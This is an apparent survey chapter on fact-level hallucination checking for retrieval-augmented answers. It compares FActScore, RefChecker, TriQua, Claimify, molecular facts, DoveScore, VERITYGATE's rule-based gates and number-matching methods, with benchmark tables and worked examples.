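Tang and colleagues acknowledge that MiniCheck does not reveal how it reached a decision, and decision models have the same limitation.

The older method of scoring chunks separately is more transparent because it shows which chunk produced the score. In the SummaC example, the table shows that summary sentence 1 got its score of 0.98 from document sentence 2, so a reviewer can compare the two sentences. An operator can get the same record from any modern checker by running it on each passage separately and storing which passage scored highest. The extra calls may be worthwhile only for claims that a person will review.

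HalluGuard-4B judges whether a document supports a claim and writes a justification that cites parts of the document. Bergeron and colleagues built it for companies that must justify their decisions. They generated claims for about 86,000 documents and had a large and a very small Qwen model each judge every claim and write a justification. Two other language models compared the responses, and the researchers kept the cases in which both preferred the large model's response. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to favour those responses, and its average score on LLM-AggreFact rose from 73.8 to 75.7.

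A justification is also generated text, so it can misquote the source or leave out the real reason for the verdict. But a reader can at least search the document for the quoted words, which a bare probability doesn't allow.

A program can split a sentence into atomic facts and check each one. Tang and colleagues found that this did not consistently improve accuracy. GPT-4's average rose from 75.3 to 75.6, while MiniCheck-FT5's fell from 74.7 to 73.3, and splitting required two to four times as many checks. On this benchmark, the main benefit of splitting is that the reviewer can see which fact failed.

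## Atomic facts in FActScore and RefChecker

Fact matching with a language model begins by splitting an answer into small facts so that each is judged separately. FActScore (2023) represents these facts as short sentences, while RefChecker (2024) uses triplets of subject, relation and object. Both extract facts only from the answer and compare them with the original text of the source, so their judging step is an entailment check on smaller claims. This also means that no fact from the source can be lost through faulty extraction.

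### FActScore step by step

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed *FActScore* to measure how much of a long text is accurate. One verdict per sentence was too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Their automatic method has four steps.

1. A program splits the text into sentences, and a language model splits each sentence into atomic facts.
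2. A search program finds the five most relevant passages for each fact. The test texts were biographies, so it searched the person's Wikipedia article.
3. A language model receives the passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?"
4. The program computes the share of facts that the source supports, and averages it over all the answers except refusals.

score(answer) = supported facts ÷ all facts

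One worked example in the prompt for step 1 splits a sentence about Michael Collins into eight facts. Five give his birth date, his retirement, his American nationality and his two professions, astronaut and test pilot. The other three are that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. Because these three overlap, a wrong year makes one of the eight facts false, a wrong mission makes two false, and a wrong job makes three false.

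In another worked example, the sentence describes Collins as the back-up Command Module Pilot for Gemini 7, but one of the listed facts wrongly gives his role as Command Module Pilot. A model that copies this pattern can extract a false fact from a true sentence.

To get human scores, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the biographies into facts, and annotators corrected the result, splitting facts further in 18 percent of cases and merging them in 34 percent. Other annotators then checked each fact against Wikipedia, for about $4 per biography. For a tenth of the biographies, two people labelled the facts.

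| System | Facts per biography | Annotators' agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 96% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 90% | 58.3% |
| Perplexity, with web search | 40.8 | 88% | 71.5% |

These systems are long out of date. Perplexity's score was also not a hallucination rate in the sense used here, because it measured support in Wikipedia rather than in the pages Perplexity had retrieved. Facts unrelated to the person lowered the score too. Perplexity's citations gave little indication of accuracy, since 36.0 percent of its supported sentences and 37.6 percent of its unsupported sentences had one.

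The automatic method estimated these scores well. For each system, the best variant came within 1.4 points of the human score, although a different variant was best for Perplexity than for the other two. Individual verdicts were much less reliable. With ChatGPT as the judge, the F1 for finding unsupported facts in Perplexity's output was 66 percent, yet the estimated score was only 0.8 points too high because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancelled out. A hallucination detector needs correct individual verdicts, so a close match on total scores is weak evidence that FActScore would work as one.

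### RefChecker's triplets

Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) objected in *RefChecker* that short sentences have no clear boundaries and often overlap. They use a language model to extract each fact as a triplet. A checker, which can be an LLM judge or a small NLI model, then compares each triplet with a reference text and labels it as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

RefChecker tested seven language models on 300 questions. A third of the questions came with no reference text, a third with retrieved web passages, as in RAG, and a third with a clean source text. The researchers chose questions on which earlier models had hallucinated most. Six experts in language processing labelled about 11,000 triplets from the 2,100 answers. Two people labelled 23 percent of the triplets and agreed on 95 percent of those. On average, the models contradicted the reference in 25 percent of triplets when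 they had no text, 13 percent with retrieved passages and 6 percent with a clean source.

Claude 2 had extracted the triplets, and the experts could discard bad ones. Any fact that Claude 2 missed never got a label, so these labels can be used to test a checker but not to test whether the extraction was complete.

Hu and colleagues also split the same answers into different kinds of units and ran seven checkers on each version. Each answer received the worst label given to any of its units. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

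| Unit | Average of seven checkers | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 47.4 | 55.9 | 46.5 |
| Sentence | 52.4 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Short facts in FActScore's style | 47.5 | 47.5 | 34.6 |
| Triplet | 55.0 | 58.8 | 41.0 |

Triplets gave the best result with six of the seven checkers. Under the worst-label rule, one false alarm can make the label for a whole answer wrong, so splitting the answer into more units gives a checker more chances to mislabel it. This may partly explain why FActScore's overlapping facts did worse than sentences. Checking triplets instead of the whole answer gained almost eight points on average across the seven checkers, but only three for GPT-4.

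RefChecker's measured hallucination rates also followed the human ones more closely than those of earlier methods. RAG was the hardest of the three settings for RefChecker, and its advantage was smallest there. With retrieved passages, the combination of Claude 2 and GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.46 for FacTool, which also splits answers into facts, and 0.33 for FActScore. RefChecker's correlation was 0.84 when the models had answered without any text.

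### One sentence in both formats

Qualifiers such as dates and exceptions cause problems for both formats. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The left-hand column below shows a manual split in FActScore's style, and the right-hand column shows the triplets that *TriQua* reports for RefChecker.

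| Short facts | Triplets |
|---|---|
| France has a population of 64.5 million. | France / has population of / 64.5 million |
| France has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026. | France's population of 64.5 million / recorded in / 2026 |
| France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. | France's population of 64.5 million / excludes / overseas departments |

Both versions let a reviewer see whether the figure, the date or the exclusion lacks support. Both also include the unqualified statement that France has 64.5 million people. A source that gives a larger total because it includes the overseas departments would contradict that statement, even though the original sentence is correct.

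The short facts keep each qualifier next to the figure, but no single fact has both qualifiers. They also repeat the figure, so a wrong figure makes three facts false, while a wrong date makes only one false. A triplet has no place for a date, so the extractor has to write another triplet about the first one. If it doesn't, the date is lost. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example "Trump, president of, US", which was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

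TriQua (August 2026) attaches the qualifiers to the triplet. The French sentence becomes one triplet about the population with two qualifiers, one for the date and one for the exclusion. The judge checks all three parts together and marks any that are wrong. Each part counts equally, so a wrong year gives a score of two thirds instead of zero.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared TriQua with RefChecker and with VeriScore, a 2024 method that writes full sentences and keeps the qualifiers in them. They ran all three on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, using recent open models. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, the average difference from the human score was 8.2 points for TriQua, 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the differences were 7.9, 10.1 and 8.8 points. TriQua was the most accurate with all five models tested, but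 its lead was usually small. Its ability to show which part of a fact is wrong is probably more useful than the gain in accuracy. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source successor to FActScore that keeps the original design.

### What extraction omits, invents and strips away

In a manual check of 30 answers in the RefChecker study, GPT-4's triplets captured 92 percent of the facts and Claude 2's captured 94 percent. In a larger automatic evaluation, a small Mistral model captured 68 percent, which rose to 85 percent after it was trained on a bigger model's output.

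In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) tested extraction more thoroughly on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They compared their own method, Claimify, with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, and ran all four on GPT-4o. They measured whether the original sentence entails each claim, how many of the sentence's checkable details the claims cover, and how many uncheckable details, such as opinions, the claims leave out.

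To test whether a claim had lost important context, researchers wrote a second version with as much context as possible, searched the web for evidence on each version separately, and compared the verdicts. If the verdicts differed, the missing context had mattered.

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out | Verdict changed by added context |
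|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 13.0% |

VeriScore's claims almost always followed from the text, but it missed 44 percent of the checkable details. DnD covered the most, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text, so a detector using it could flag an answer for something that wasn't in the answer. Even Claimify missed one checkable detail in eight. GPT-4o did most of the grading as well as the extraction, although the researchers checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with it.

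All four methods produced some claims that left out context that could change the verdict. In one of the researchers' examples, a podcast guest defends government regulation of electric vehicles, but the extracted claim is only that he supports government regulations. Evidence that he opposes regulation of AI could make that claim look false. In a RAG system, missing context should change fewer verdicts because the checker has a fixed set of passages, but a passage about a different person or year can still lead to a wrong verdict.

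Claimify uses a model to first remove the uncheckable parts of each sentence, then look for ambiguity, and finally split the sentence into claims, with any inferred context in square brackets. If the surrounding text doesn't settle an ambiguity, Claimify skips the sentence. This avoids judging a possible misreading, but leaves the sentence unchecked. A hallucination detector should send such sentences to a person instead of letting them pass.

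### Adding context back

In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) studied claims about people who share a name. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough if a document about another Ann Jansson can support the claim. They argue for "molecular" facts, which add just enough detail to identify the subject, such as "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer". Their method uses a language model to check whether the name is ambiguous and what kind of detail would resolve the ambiguity, and then to rewrite the fact.

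The researchers tested this on 726 claims from biographies, using AlignScore as the checker. A verdict on a supported claim counted as correct only if the evidence was about the right person.

| Version of the claim | Overall accuracy | Supported claims judged correctly | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
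| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |

Molecular facts reduced the false-verification rate from 78 to 61 percent. That is still very poor, but the researchers deliberately chose confusing names, and a company's documents may contain few people or products that share a name.

The checker must also verify any context added to a claim. If a model rewrites "The album was released in 2018" to identify the album as a compilation, a source that confirms the year but does not mention that it is a compilation no longer supports the whole claim. To measure this problem, Gunjal and Durrett generated articles that supported every fact in an answer except one. They found that unnecessary details could cause such failures in 1.7 percent of claims with SAFE's cautious prompt and 9.6 percent with the simple one. These rates are low for a single claim,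 but a biography contains dozens of claims that could each fail this way.

### How far to split

People and programs disagree on what counts as a single fact. Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison in which the average number of facts per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT usually produced more. Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that splitting has a natural stopping point, since the claim that California banned plastic bags could yield the further claim that California exists.

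The score depends on how many facts the answer is split into. If an answer about California states the wrong year for the ban, splitting it into two facts, the ban and its year, gives a score of 50 percent. Counting California's existence as a third fact raises the score to 67 percent, though the answer hasn't changed. Scores from two splitting methods are therefore not comparable. Trivial facts affect a detector less if it flags facts individually, though each one still requires a model call.

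Splitting a text can also change its meaning. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a system that splits complex search questions into separate conditions. In a sample of 30 questions, the model Gemini 3 Flash made one error, when it turned the condition that an author "was nominated twice" for an award into two statements and lost the count. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that a bad split can make the final verdict wrong even if the checker judges every part correctly.

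Leaving claims whole can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in its error analysis that checkers tended to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

In MiniCheck's tests, described in the previous section, splitting claims into facts did not consistently improve accuracy. This may be partly due to the evidence each fact was checked against. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved accuracy only when each part came with evidence matched to it. When every part came with the evidence for the whole claim, splitting did not help on two of the datasets and could make the results worse. A RAG system retrieves passages for the user's question, not for each fact in the answer. A checker that splits the answer should therefore search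 those passages for each fact, as FActScore does with Wikipedia.

Results on numerical claims are consistent with this. *QuanTemp* (2024) found that breaking such claims into questions improved verification, especially for partly correct claims, because it led to better evidence. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that similar questions reduced a reasoning model's accuracy. Some questions concerned side issues and led the model's reasoning away from the central fact. The model also sampled several lines of reasoning, which already covered different aspects of the claim.

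Recent work tries to adjust the splitting to the text or the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some checkers do not perform best on fully atomic facts, and trained a small model to choose how far to split for a given checker. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses fixed limits for the same purpose. *MedSNIP* (2026) has different rules for two kinds of medical text. It makes each side effect of a drug a separate fact in consumer advice, but normally keeps a sentence or a chain of cause and effect whole in descriptions of clinical cases.

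*The Warrant Gap* (2026) judges the parts again alongside the full claim. It found that forcing every claim into fixed slots, such as who, what and when, reduced accuracy on short claims, while splitting claims into atomic facts gave results much closer to those from judging the claim directly. For a RAG system, it seems sensible to split only sentences that contain several facts and to show the judge the original sentence with each fact.

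### True statements in a false order

A text can mislead even if every fact in it is true. Suppose a source says that a company fired an employee in March, he reported a safety fault in April and he received a settlement in June. An answer that mentions the safety report before the firing suggests that the company fired him for reporting the fault. FActScore would give this answer 100 percent if the splitter extracted only the three events.

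In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built MontageLie, a benchmark that uses stories with events in a false order. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and used GPT-4o mini to split each one into events in chronological order. A program shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new story in which they happened in the shuffled order. The model was instructed to avoid unnecessary linking phrases, so the false order is mostly implied.

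Each summary has four misleading versions. The easiest to detect has 80 to 90 percent of event pairs in the wrong order, and the hardest has 5 to 15 percent. The researchers also rewrote the true summaries with devices such as flashbacks, which change the order in which events are told but not the order in which they happened. Annotators checked 200 of the misleading texts and found that almost all changed the meaning while keeping the events intact.

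The table gives each checker's AUC for telling the true summaries from the misleading ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Checker | What it judges | Most reordered | Least reordered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | Atomic facts | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SummaC, second version | Sentences | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
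| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | Events and their order | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore did no better than guessing with GPT-4o mini as its judge. The same model reached 0.64 when it judged the whole text, so splitting the text into separate facts removed information the model could otherwise use. A stronger judge would not fix this, because the separate facts are true. The low scores for whole-text judges are less conclusive, because the models tested were small or are now old and the source texts averaged 4,200 words. A current frontier model would probably do better.

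Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore as a fix. It separates events from descriptions, checks each fact, and then sorts the correct events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the answer. The order score is one minus the share of event pairs that the answer reverses.

DoveScore = *α* × share of events correct × order score + (1 − *α*) × share of descriptions correct

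Here *α* is the share of facts that are events. The answer about the dismissal has three correct events and no descriptions. One of its three pairs of events is reversed, so it scores 0.67 instead of 1. DoveScore's average on the benchmark was 15 points higher than FActScore's, but only one point higher than GPT-4o mini's when it read the whole text. Anyone who wants to catch events in the wrong order could therefore get nearly the same result with one extra model call that judges the whole answer.

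DoveScore checks the order of events but not causation, so it can miss a false cause implied by an answer that keeps the events in the right order. If the cause is explicit, as in "because he reported a fault", a splitter can extract it as a separate fact. TriQua has qualifiers for cause and sequence, and *MedSNIP* keeps causal chains whole, but both work on relations within a sentence or two. Checking an implied link between distant sentences still requires a judge that reads them together.

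MontageLie's stories were written to deceive, so its results do not show how often ordinary RAG answers put events in a false order. The risk is probably small for a question about a meals limit and larger for a summary of a legal dispute or a patient's history.

### Model calls and independence

Suppose an answer has three sentences and ten facts. If every splitting, rewriting and judging step is a separate call to a language model, the methods need the following numbers of calls.

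| Method | Preparing the facts | Judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One verdict per sentence | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| RefChecker | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| FActScore | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Claimify, then one verdict per fact | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| FActScore with molecular facts | 23 | 10 | 33 |

FActScore uses one call to split each sentence into facts and one to judge each fact. Molecular facts add two calls per fact. The judging calls can run at the same time, so the delay grows less than the total compute. A program could ask for all ten verdicts in one call, though an error on one fact might then affect the others. A small NLI model can replace the judge and make the ten judgements with little compute. HallDetect and RT4CHART use such a model to test extracted claims for entailment. VERITYGATE compares names and numbers by fixed rules, so that step needs no model.

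A reviewer can see exactly which fact lacks support but still has to find where the answer states it. FActScore splits the answer one sentence at a time, so a program can easily record which sentence each fact came from. RefChecker extracts triplets from the whole answer at once and then has to match them to the text by similarity of meaning, a method Hu and colleagues call rudimentary.

The choice of both extractor and judge determines whether fact matching is independent of the generator's model family. A judge that relies on what it learned in training may accept a hallucination that the generator produced from similar training data. In the FActScore study, a judge given Wikipedia passages accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, although his article describes him as Canadian. The researchers attribute the error to his name. When Claude 2 was RefChecker's judge, it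 had a similar problem, accepting as supported 22 percent of the 2,622 triplets that the reference could neither confirm nor refute. Both judges are old, but a company can test a current one by giving it true facts missing from the source and counting how many it accepts.

An extractor from the same family as the generator may also assign an ambiguous sentence the same meaning as the generator, while a human reader understands it differently. Adding more judges does not fix extraction errors, because even unrelated judges that receive the same list of facts will miss whatever the extractor left out. A second check should therefore use the original answer.

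## Rule-based matching of entities and numbers in VERITYGATE

FActScore and RefChecker use a model to decide whether a fact matches the source. If each fact comes in separate typed fields for names, numbers and the kind of statement, a program can instead decide by fixed rules, looking the fact up in a list. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) tested such a checker on an assistant that explains credit card recommendations.

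In this assistant, an optimisation program chooses the one to three cards that best suit a household's spending, and a language model then explains the choice. The evidence is the optimiser's output, typically 14 to 22 records, instead of retrieved text. Each record has an identifier and a type, such as the type that gives a card's annual fee and break-even point. A program collects the names and numbers in the records into two lists of permitted strings, which go into the model's prompt with the records.

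### Four gates

The model must return every claim as a sentence with a form attached. The form gives the claim's type and lists the record identifiers, names and numbers it relies on. Four rules, which Gupta calls gates, check the form:

1. Every record identifier must exist in the optimiser's output.
2. Every name must be on the list of permitted names.
3. Every number must match a permitted string character for character, although the integers 0 to 3 always pass.
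4. Some types of claim must cite a particular type of record. A comparison of two cards, for example, must cite a record that names the winner in a spending category.

In one of Gupta's simplified examples, the model outputs the claim that the card us-bank-altitude-go earns $1031.00 with no credits or fee, so its net value is also $1031.00.

| Gate | Entry on the form | What the program looks up | Result |
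|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifiers | ev_5 | Whether record ev_5 exists | Passes |
| 2. Entities | us-bank-altitude-go | Whether the card is on the list of names | Passes |
| 3. Numbers | 1031.00 | Whether the string is on the list of numbers | Passes |
| 4. Claim type | Fee justification | Whether ev_5 is a fee break-even record | Passes |

The assistant shows the sentence to the user. Another claim, that a Citi card beats Amex Gold on dining, fails at gate 2 because Amex Gold is not on that household's list. The program drops the claim or returns it to the model with the error message.

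The gates check each field separately, so no rule ties 1031.00 to this card. If the model had written the same sentence about another permitted card and still cited ev_5, the claim would have passed all four gates. Sentence (e) of the meals answer contains the same kind of error, a real date attached to the wrong limit.

### Why a rejection is not always a hallucination

Gupta combined 50 spending profiles with three goals. For each combination, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote one explanation from a prompt with all the records and another from a prompt with only a short summary. This made 900 explanations without repair and another 900 with it. When the models had all the records but no repair, the gates rejected 80.3 percent of GPT-4o-mini's claims, 59.9 percent of Llama's and 47.9 percent of Sonnet's.

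Gupta warns that these are not hallucination rates. A claim can fail even if its sentence is true, most often because the form cites the wrong type of record. After one repair pass, at least 97 percent of each model's rejected claims failed gate 4. In a smaller rerun, 138 of 139 such claims cited something, but not a record of the required type. This resembles sentence (b) of the meals answer, which is supported but has the wrong citation marker. The first prompt also didn't tell the models which type of record each claim needed, so the rates partly measure how well the models guessed this rule.

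Three people judged 25 gate 4 rejections without seeing the rule, and in 22 cases at least two of them agreed that the cited records were poor support for the claim.

The first three gates matched human judgment less well. Three raters judged whether the names and numbers in each sentence appeared in the evidence, and their majority verdict matched the checker's on only 12 of 24 claims. The checker rejected four claims that all three raters accepted, mainly because the form gave a number such as 2400.0 where the list had 2400.00. It also passed one claim with an empty form, which all three raters rejected. The true share of unsupported sentences could therefore be higher or lower than the rejection rate.

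### One repair pass

In the repair pass, the program sends the model its original prompt with up to ten error messages and asks for a corrected set of claims. The table shows the results for explanations based on all the records. Survival is the share of claims that pass all four gates. The number of claims written can be estimated from the other two columns.

| Model | Claims written per explanation | Survival | Verified claims per explanation |
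|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.1 → 6.2 | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.7 → 8.7 | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.7 → 12.3 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

All three models wrote fewer claims after the error messages. Sonnet's survival rose, but its users received about half a verified claim less per explanation. Llama's users lost more than that, and its small gain in survival could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini's survival clearly rose, but its gain in verified claims could also be due to chance.

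Survival rate alone favors models that write little. GPT-4o-mini had a higher survival rate with only the summary than with all the records (26.1 against 19.7 percent before repair), but it produced fewer verified claims (1.29 against 1.60). A model can raise its number of verified claims, however, by adding trivial statements.

A second pass raised Sonnet's survival by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Even after one pass, about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations contained no verified claim, so a product that shows only verified text needs a fallback, such as a fixed template.

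### Matching entities in free text

A retrieval-augmented system usually has passages instead of typed records. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extract names, numbers and noun phrases directly from the answer, so their method doesn't depend on what the generator declares. For each item, a program searches the passages by keywords and embeddings and picks the most relevant stretch of text. It then computes

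support = *a* × identity + *b* × similarity + *c* × number overlap

Identity is 1 if the item appears word for word in the evidence, and otherwise measures how many words the two share. Similarity compares their embeddings. Number overlap is the count of numbers found in both, divided by the count of distinct numbers found in either. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 for a numerical item, and 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for a name. The full score also includes a bonus when the evidence contains key terms from the question, and a penalty for explicit contradictions.

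Suppose the evidence is "Staff must file claims within 30 days" and the similarity is 0.6. The item "30 days" scores 0.25 for identity, 0.15 for similarity and 0.50 for overlap, a total of 0.90. If "90 days" has an identity of 0.5 for the shared word "days", it scores 0.125 + 0.15 + 0, or about 0.28. If the evidence also contained the €60 limit, the overlap for "30 days" would fall to one half and its score to 0.65, although the deadline is correct.

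The program also recomputes the score after removing the strongest piece of evidence, and after stripping out punctuation, extra spaces or symbols. It treats a large drop as a sign of an accidental match. This could penalise a true fact that only one passage contains, but leaving the step out of the training lowered the average AUC with the largest model by 5.5 points, more than leaving out any other component.

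The published results do not measure these rules directly. Jia and colleagues used the scores to mark unsupported items in training answers, then trained language models to add the marks themselves. They tested the models on RAGTruth, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several Wikipedia articles, and on DelucionQA, which covers car manuals. The table gives the average AUC for detecting answers with hallucinations. TSV, the strongest of the eleven methods compared, looks for errors in a model's internal representations.

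| Model | Entity verification | TSV | RefChecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.847 | 0.824 | 0.744 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.796 | 0.770 | 0.729 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.876 | 0.842 | 0.756 |

The gains over TSV are 2.3, 2.6 and 3.3 points. The comparison included neither MiniCheck nor a decision model, so it does not show whether entity verification beats a good entailment checker. The trained models' AUC for identifying individual wrong items in RAGTruth was only 0.77 to 0.78.

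One published example shows why marking items can mislead. A model was asked which of two mountains is taller and answered Masherbrum, at 7,821 metres, compared with 7,823 metres for Khunyang Chhish. Both heights match the passages, and only the comparison is wrong. The trained checker marked "Masherbrum" and "7821 m" as unsupported. The checker caught the wrong answer, but a reviewer who looked up the marked height would find it in the source.

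### Rounding, conversion and paraphrase

The same quantity can take many forms, and each one requires its own rule. The examples below use the meals policy.

| Source | Answer | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| €60 | €60.00 | Comparison of values instead of strings |
| 30 days | 720 hours | A conversion table |
| 30 days | About a month | A tolerance and a list of words such as "about" |
| €60 abroad, €40 at home | €20 more abroad | Subtraction, and knowledge of which limits to subtract |

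Names cause similar trouble. VERITYGATE rejects "Amex Blue Cash" if the optimiser's name for the card is "amex-bcp", unless someone adds the alias.

A checker that compares numbers by value can still flag equivalent quantities when their units differ. The checker in *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), which looks for facts altered by rewriting tools, treats $1.9 billion and 1,900 million as equal. But it counts any change of unit as an alteration, so it flagged a change from "two decades" to "twenty years". In a check on development texts, the AI assistant that wrote the checker judged 26 of the 31 flags correct, and two of the five disputed flags were exact unit conversions like this one.

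Tolerances have to suit the use. Rounding to whole numbers may be acceptable in a news summary, but it should not be accepted for a drug dose. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) lets an operator choose among exact matching, rounding, sanctioned aliases such as "K" for thousand, and a margin for numbers with a qualifier such as "about". If the World Bank's figure for growth in the Philippines is 5.7 percent, an answer of 6 percent fails an exact match but passes if the policy rounds to whole numbers. That policy would also accept 6.4 percent, because it rounds both figures before comparing them.

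### The number rule in GauntletScore

GauntletScore, the checker that Hobbs and Hinson sell, applies a number-comparison rule after its models have judged a claim. On the 29,320 test claims in LLM-AggreFact, the rule wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones, which is almost four false alarms for each hallucination caught.

The effect on balanced accuracy is less clear, because supported claims are far more common. The rule rejected 107 of 22,832 supported claims (0.47 percent) and caught 29 of 6,488 unsupported ones (0.45 percent). With all the claims pooled, the rule would lower balanced accuracy by only about 0.01 percentage points.

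The benchmark instead weights its eleven datasets equally, so the effect depends on which datasets the 136 claims came from. Catching one more unsupported claim in AggreFact-CNN, which has few of them, adds almost a point to that dataset's score. Wrongly rejecting one supported claim lowers a dataset's score by only 0.003 points in RAGTruth, which has 15,102 of them, but by 0.45 points in WiCE, which has 111. Hobbs and Hinson give only the totals, so it is unclear whether the rule raised or lowered the published average. They had adopted the rule because of results on development data and left it unchanged after the test because they had no fresh data on which to judge a revision.

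### The right number for the wrong thing

An answer can be wrong even when its number exactly matches one in the source. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked three AI agents 540 questions about American company filings. One question was how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of a single firm in the group. The group as a whole held 2,854,645 shares.

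The researchers scored separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right company, concept, period, unit and scope. In 68 to 82 percent of the agents' failing claims, the number matched but referred to the wrong thing. The researchers also counted correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as a match. Without those cases the range is 54 to 72 percent, so a checker that only looks for the number in the source would still miss most of these agents' errors.

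Catching some errors requires matching more fields. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) matches each number to a fact the company has filed with machine-readable labels for its concept, period and unit. A solver then checks whether the answer follows from those facts and an approved formula. On 600 questions answered by the model Qwen3-30B, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while an LLM judge accepted 166 correct and 87 wrong ones.

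### Building and maintaining the schema

These results depend on a schema, which defines the fields, permitted names and rules that the program uses to make comparisons. VeriFin's registry defines 59 financial metrics, 17 arithmetic operations and 126 concepts. With answers from GPT-5.5, VeriFin reached a verdict on all 600 questions in the benchmark that its developers built from filings, but on only 70 percent of the questions from a second financial dataset and 80 percent from a third. It also rejected some correct answers when its planning step chose the wrong period or sign.

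Rules may also have to change with the documents. Investment managers reported the value of their holdings in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and in dollars afterwards, so a program without the new rule would misread every later filing by a factor of a thousand. Zhu and colleagues listed 216 rules that affect their reference answers, 194 of which were their own design choices. When they corrected faults in their scoring program and rescored the same answers, the share of Claude Opus 5.5's claims that passed the test of meaning rose from 70.8 to 93.8 percent, so the faults had caused most of the apparent errors.

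Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks answers against formal rules, and it treats maintaining those rules as a continuing task. Its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces tools that revise a customer's rules when they fail the customer's tests and rewrite variable descriptions that cause ambiguity.

VERITYGATE's claim types apply only to credit cards, and Gupta has not tested the method in another field. To use it on the meals policy, someone would have to define records for limits, deadlines and required documents, fill them in from the text, and revise them whenever the finance department added a new kind of rule. This work is easier to justify for thousands of similar questions about prices or account balances than for a varied collection of manuals.

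VERITYGATE always produces the same verdict for the same claim and records, and the error message includes the string that failed. The comparison uses no language model, so it has no bias towards a particular model family. One processor core takes about 9 millionths of a second to check an explanation with 14 claims. But the generator fills in the form, so VERITYGATE depends on the generator's declarations, just as citation checking does.

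### Statements with nothing to match

If a model leaves the lists on the form empty, the first three gates have nothing to check. Gate 4 has no rule for two of the six claim types, spending allocation and thresholds. A claim of either type with an empty form therefore passes whatever its sentence contains. A program could check some of these claims by extracting names and numbers from the sentence itself, as Jia and colleagues do. It would still pass a sentence such as "Staff need a manager's approval", which contains no number or proper name.

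A safer design gives such statements a separate verdict. AWS's service returns "NO_TRANSLATIONS" when a statement matches none of its variables. According to AWS, this means that the statement is off topic or the rules lack a variable for it. Solatorio displays untagged numbers as ordinary text and puts a verification mark only on tagged numbers that pass the check.

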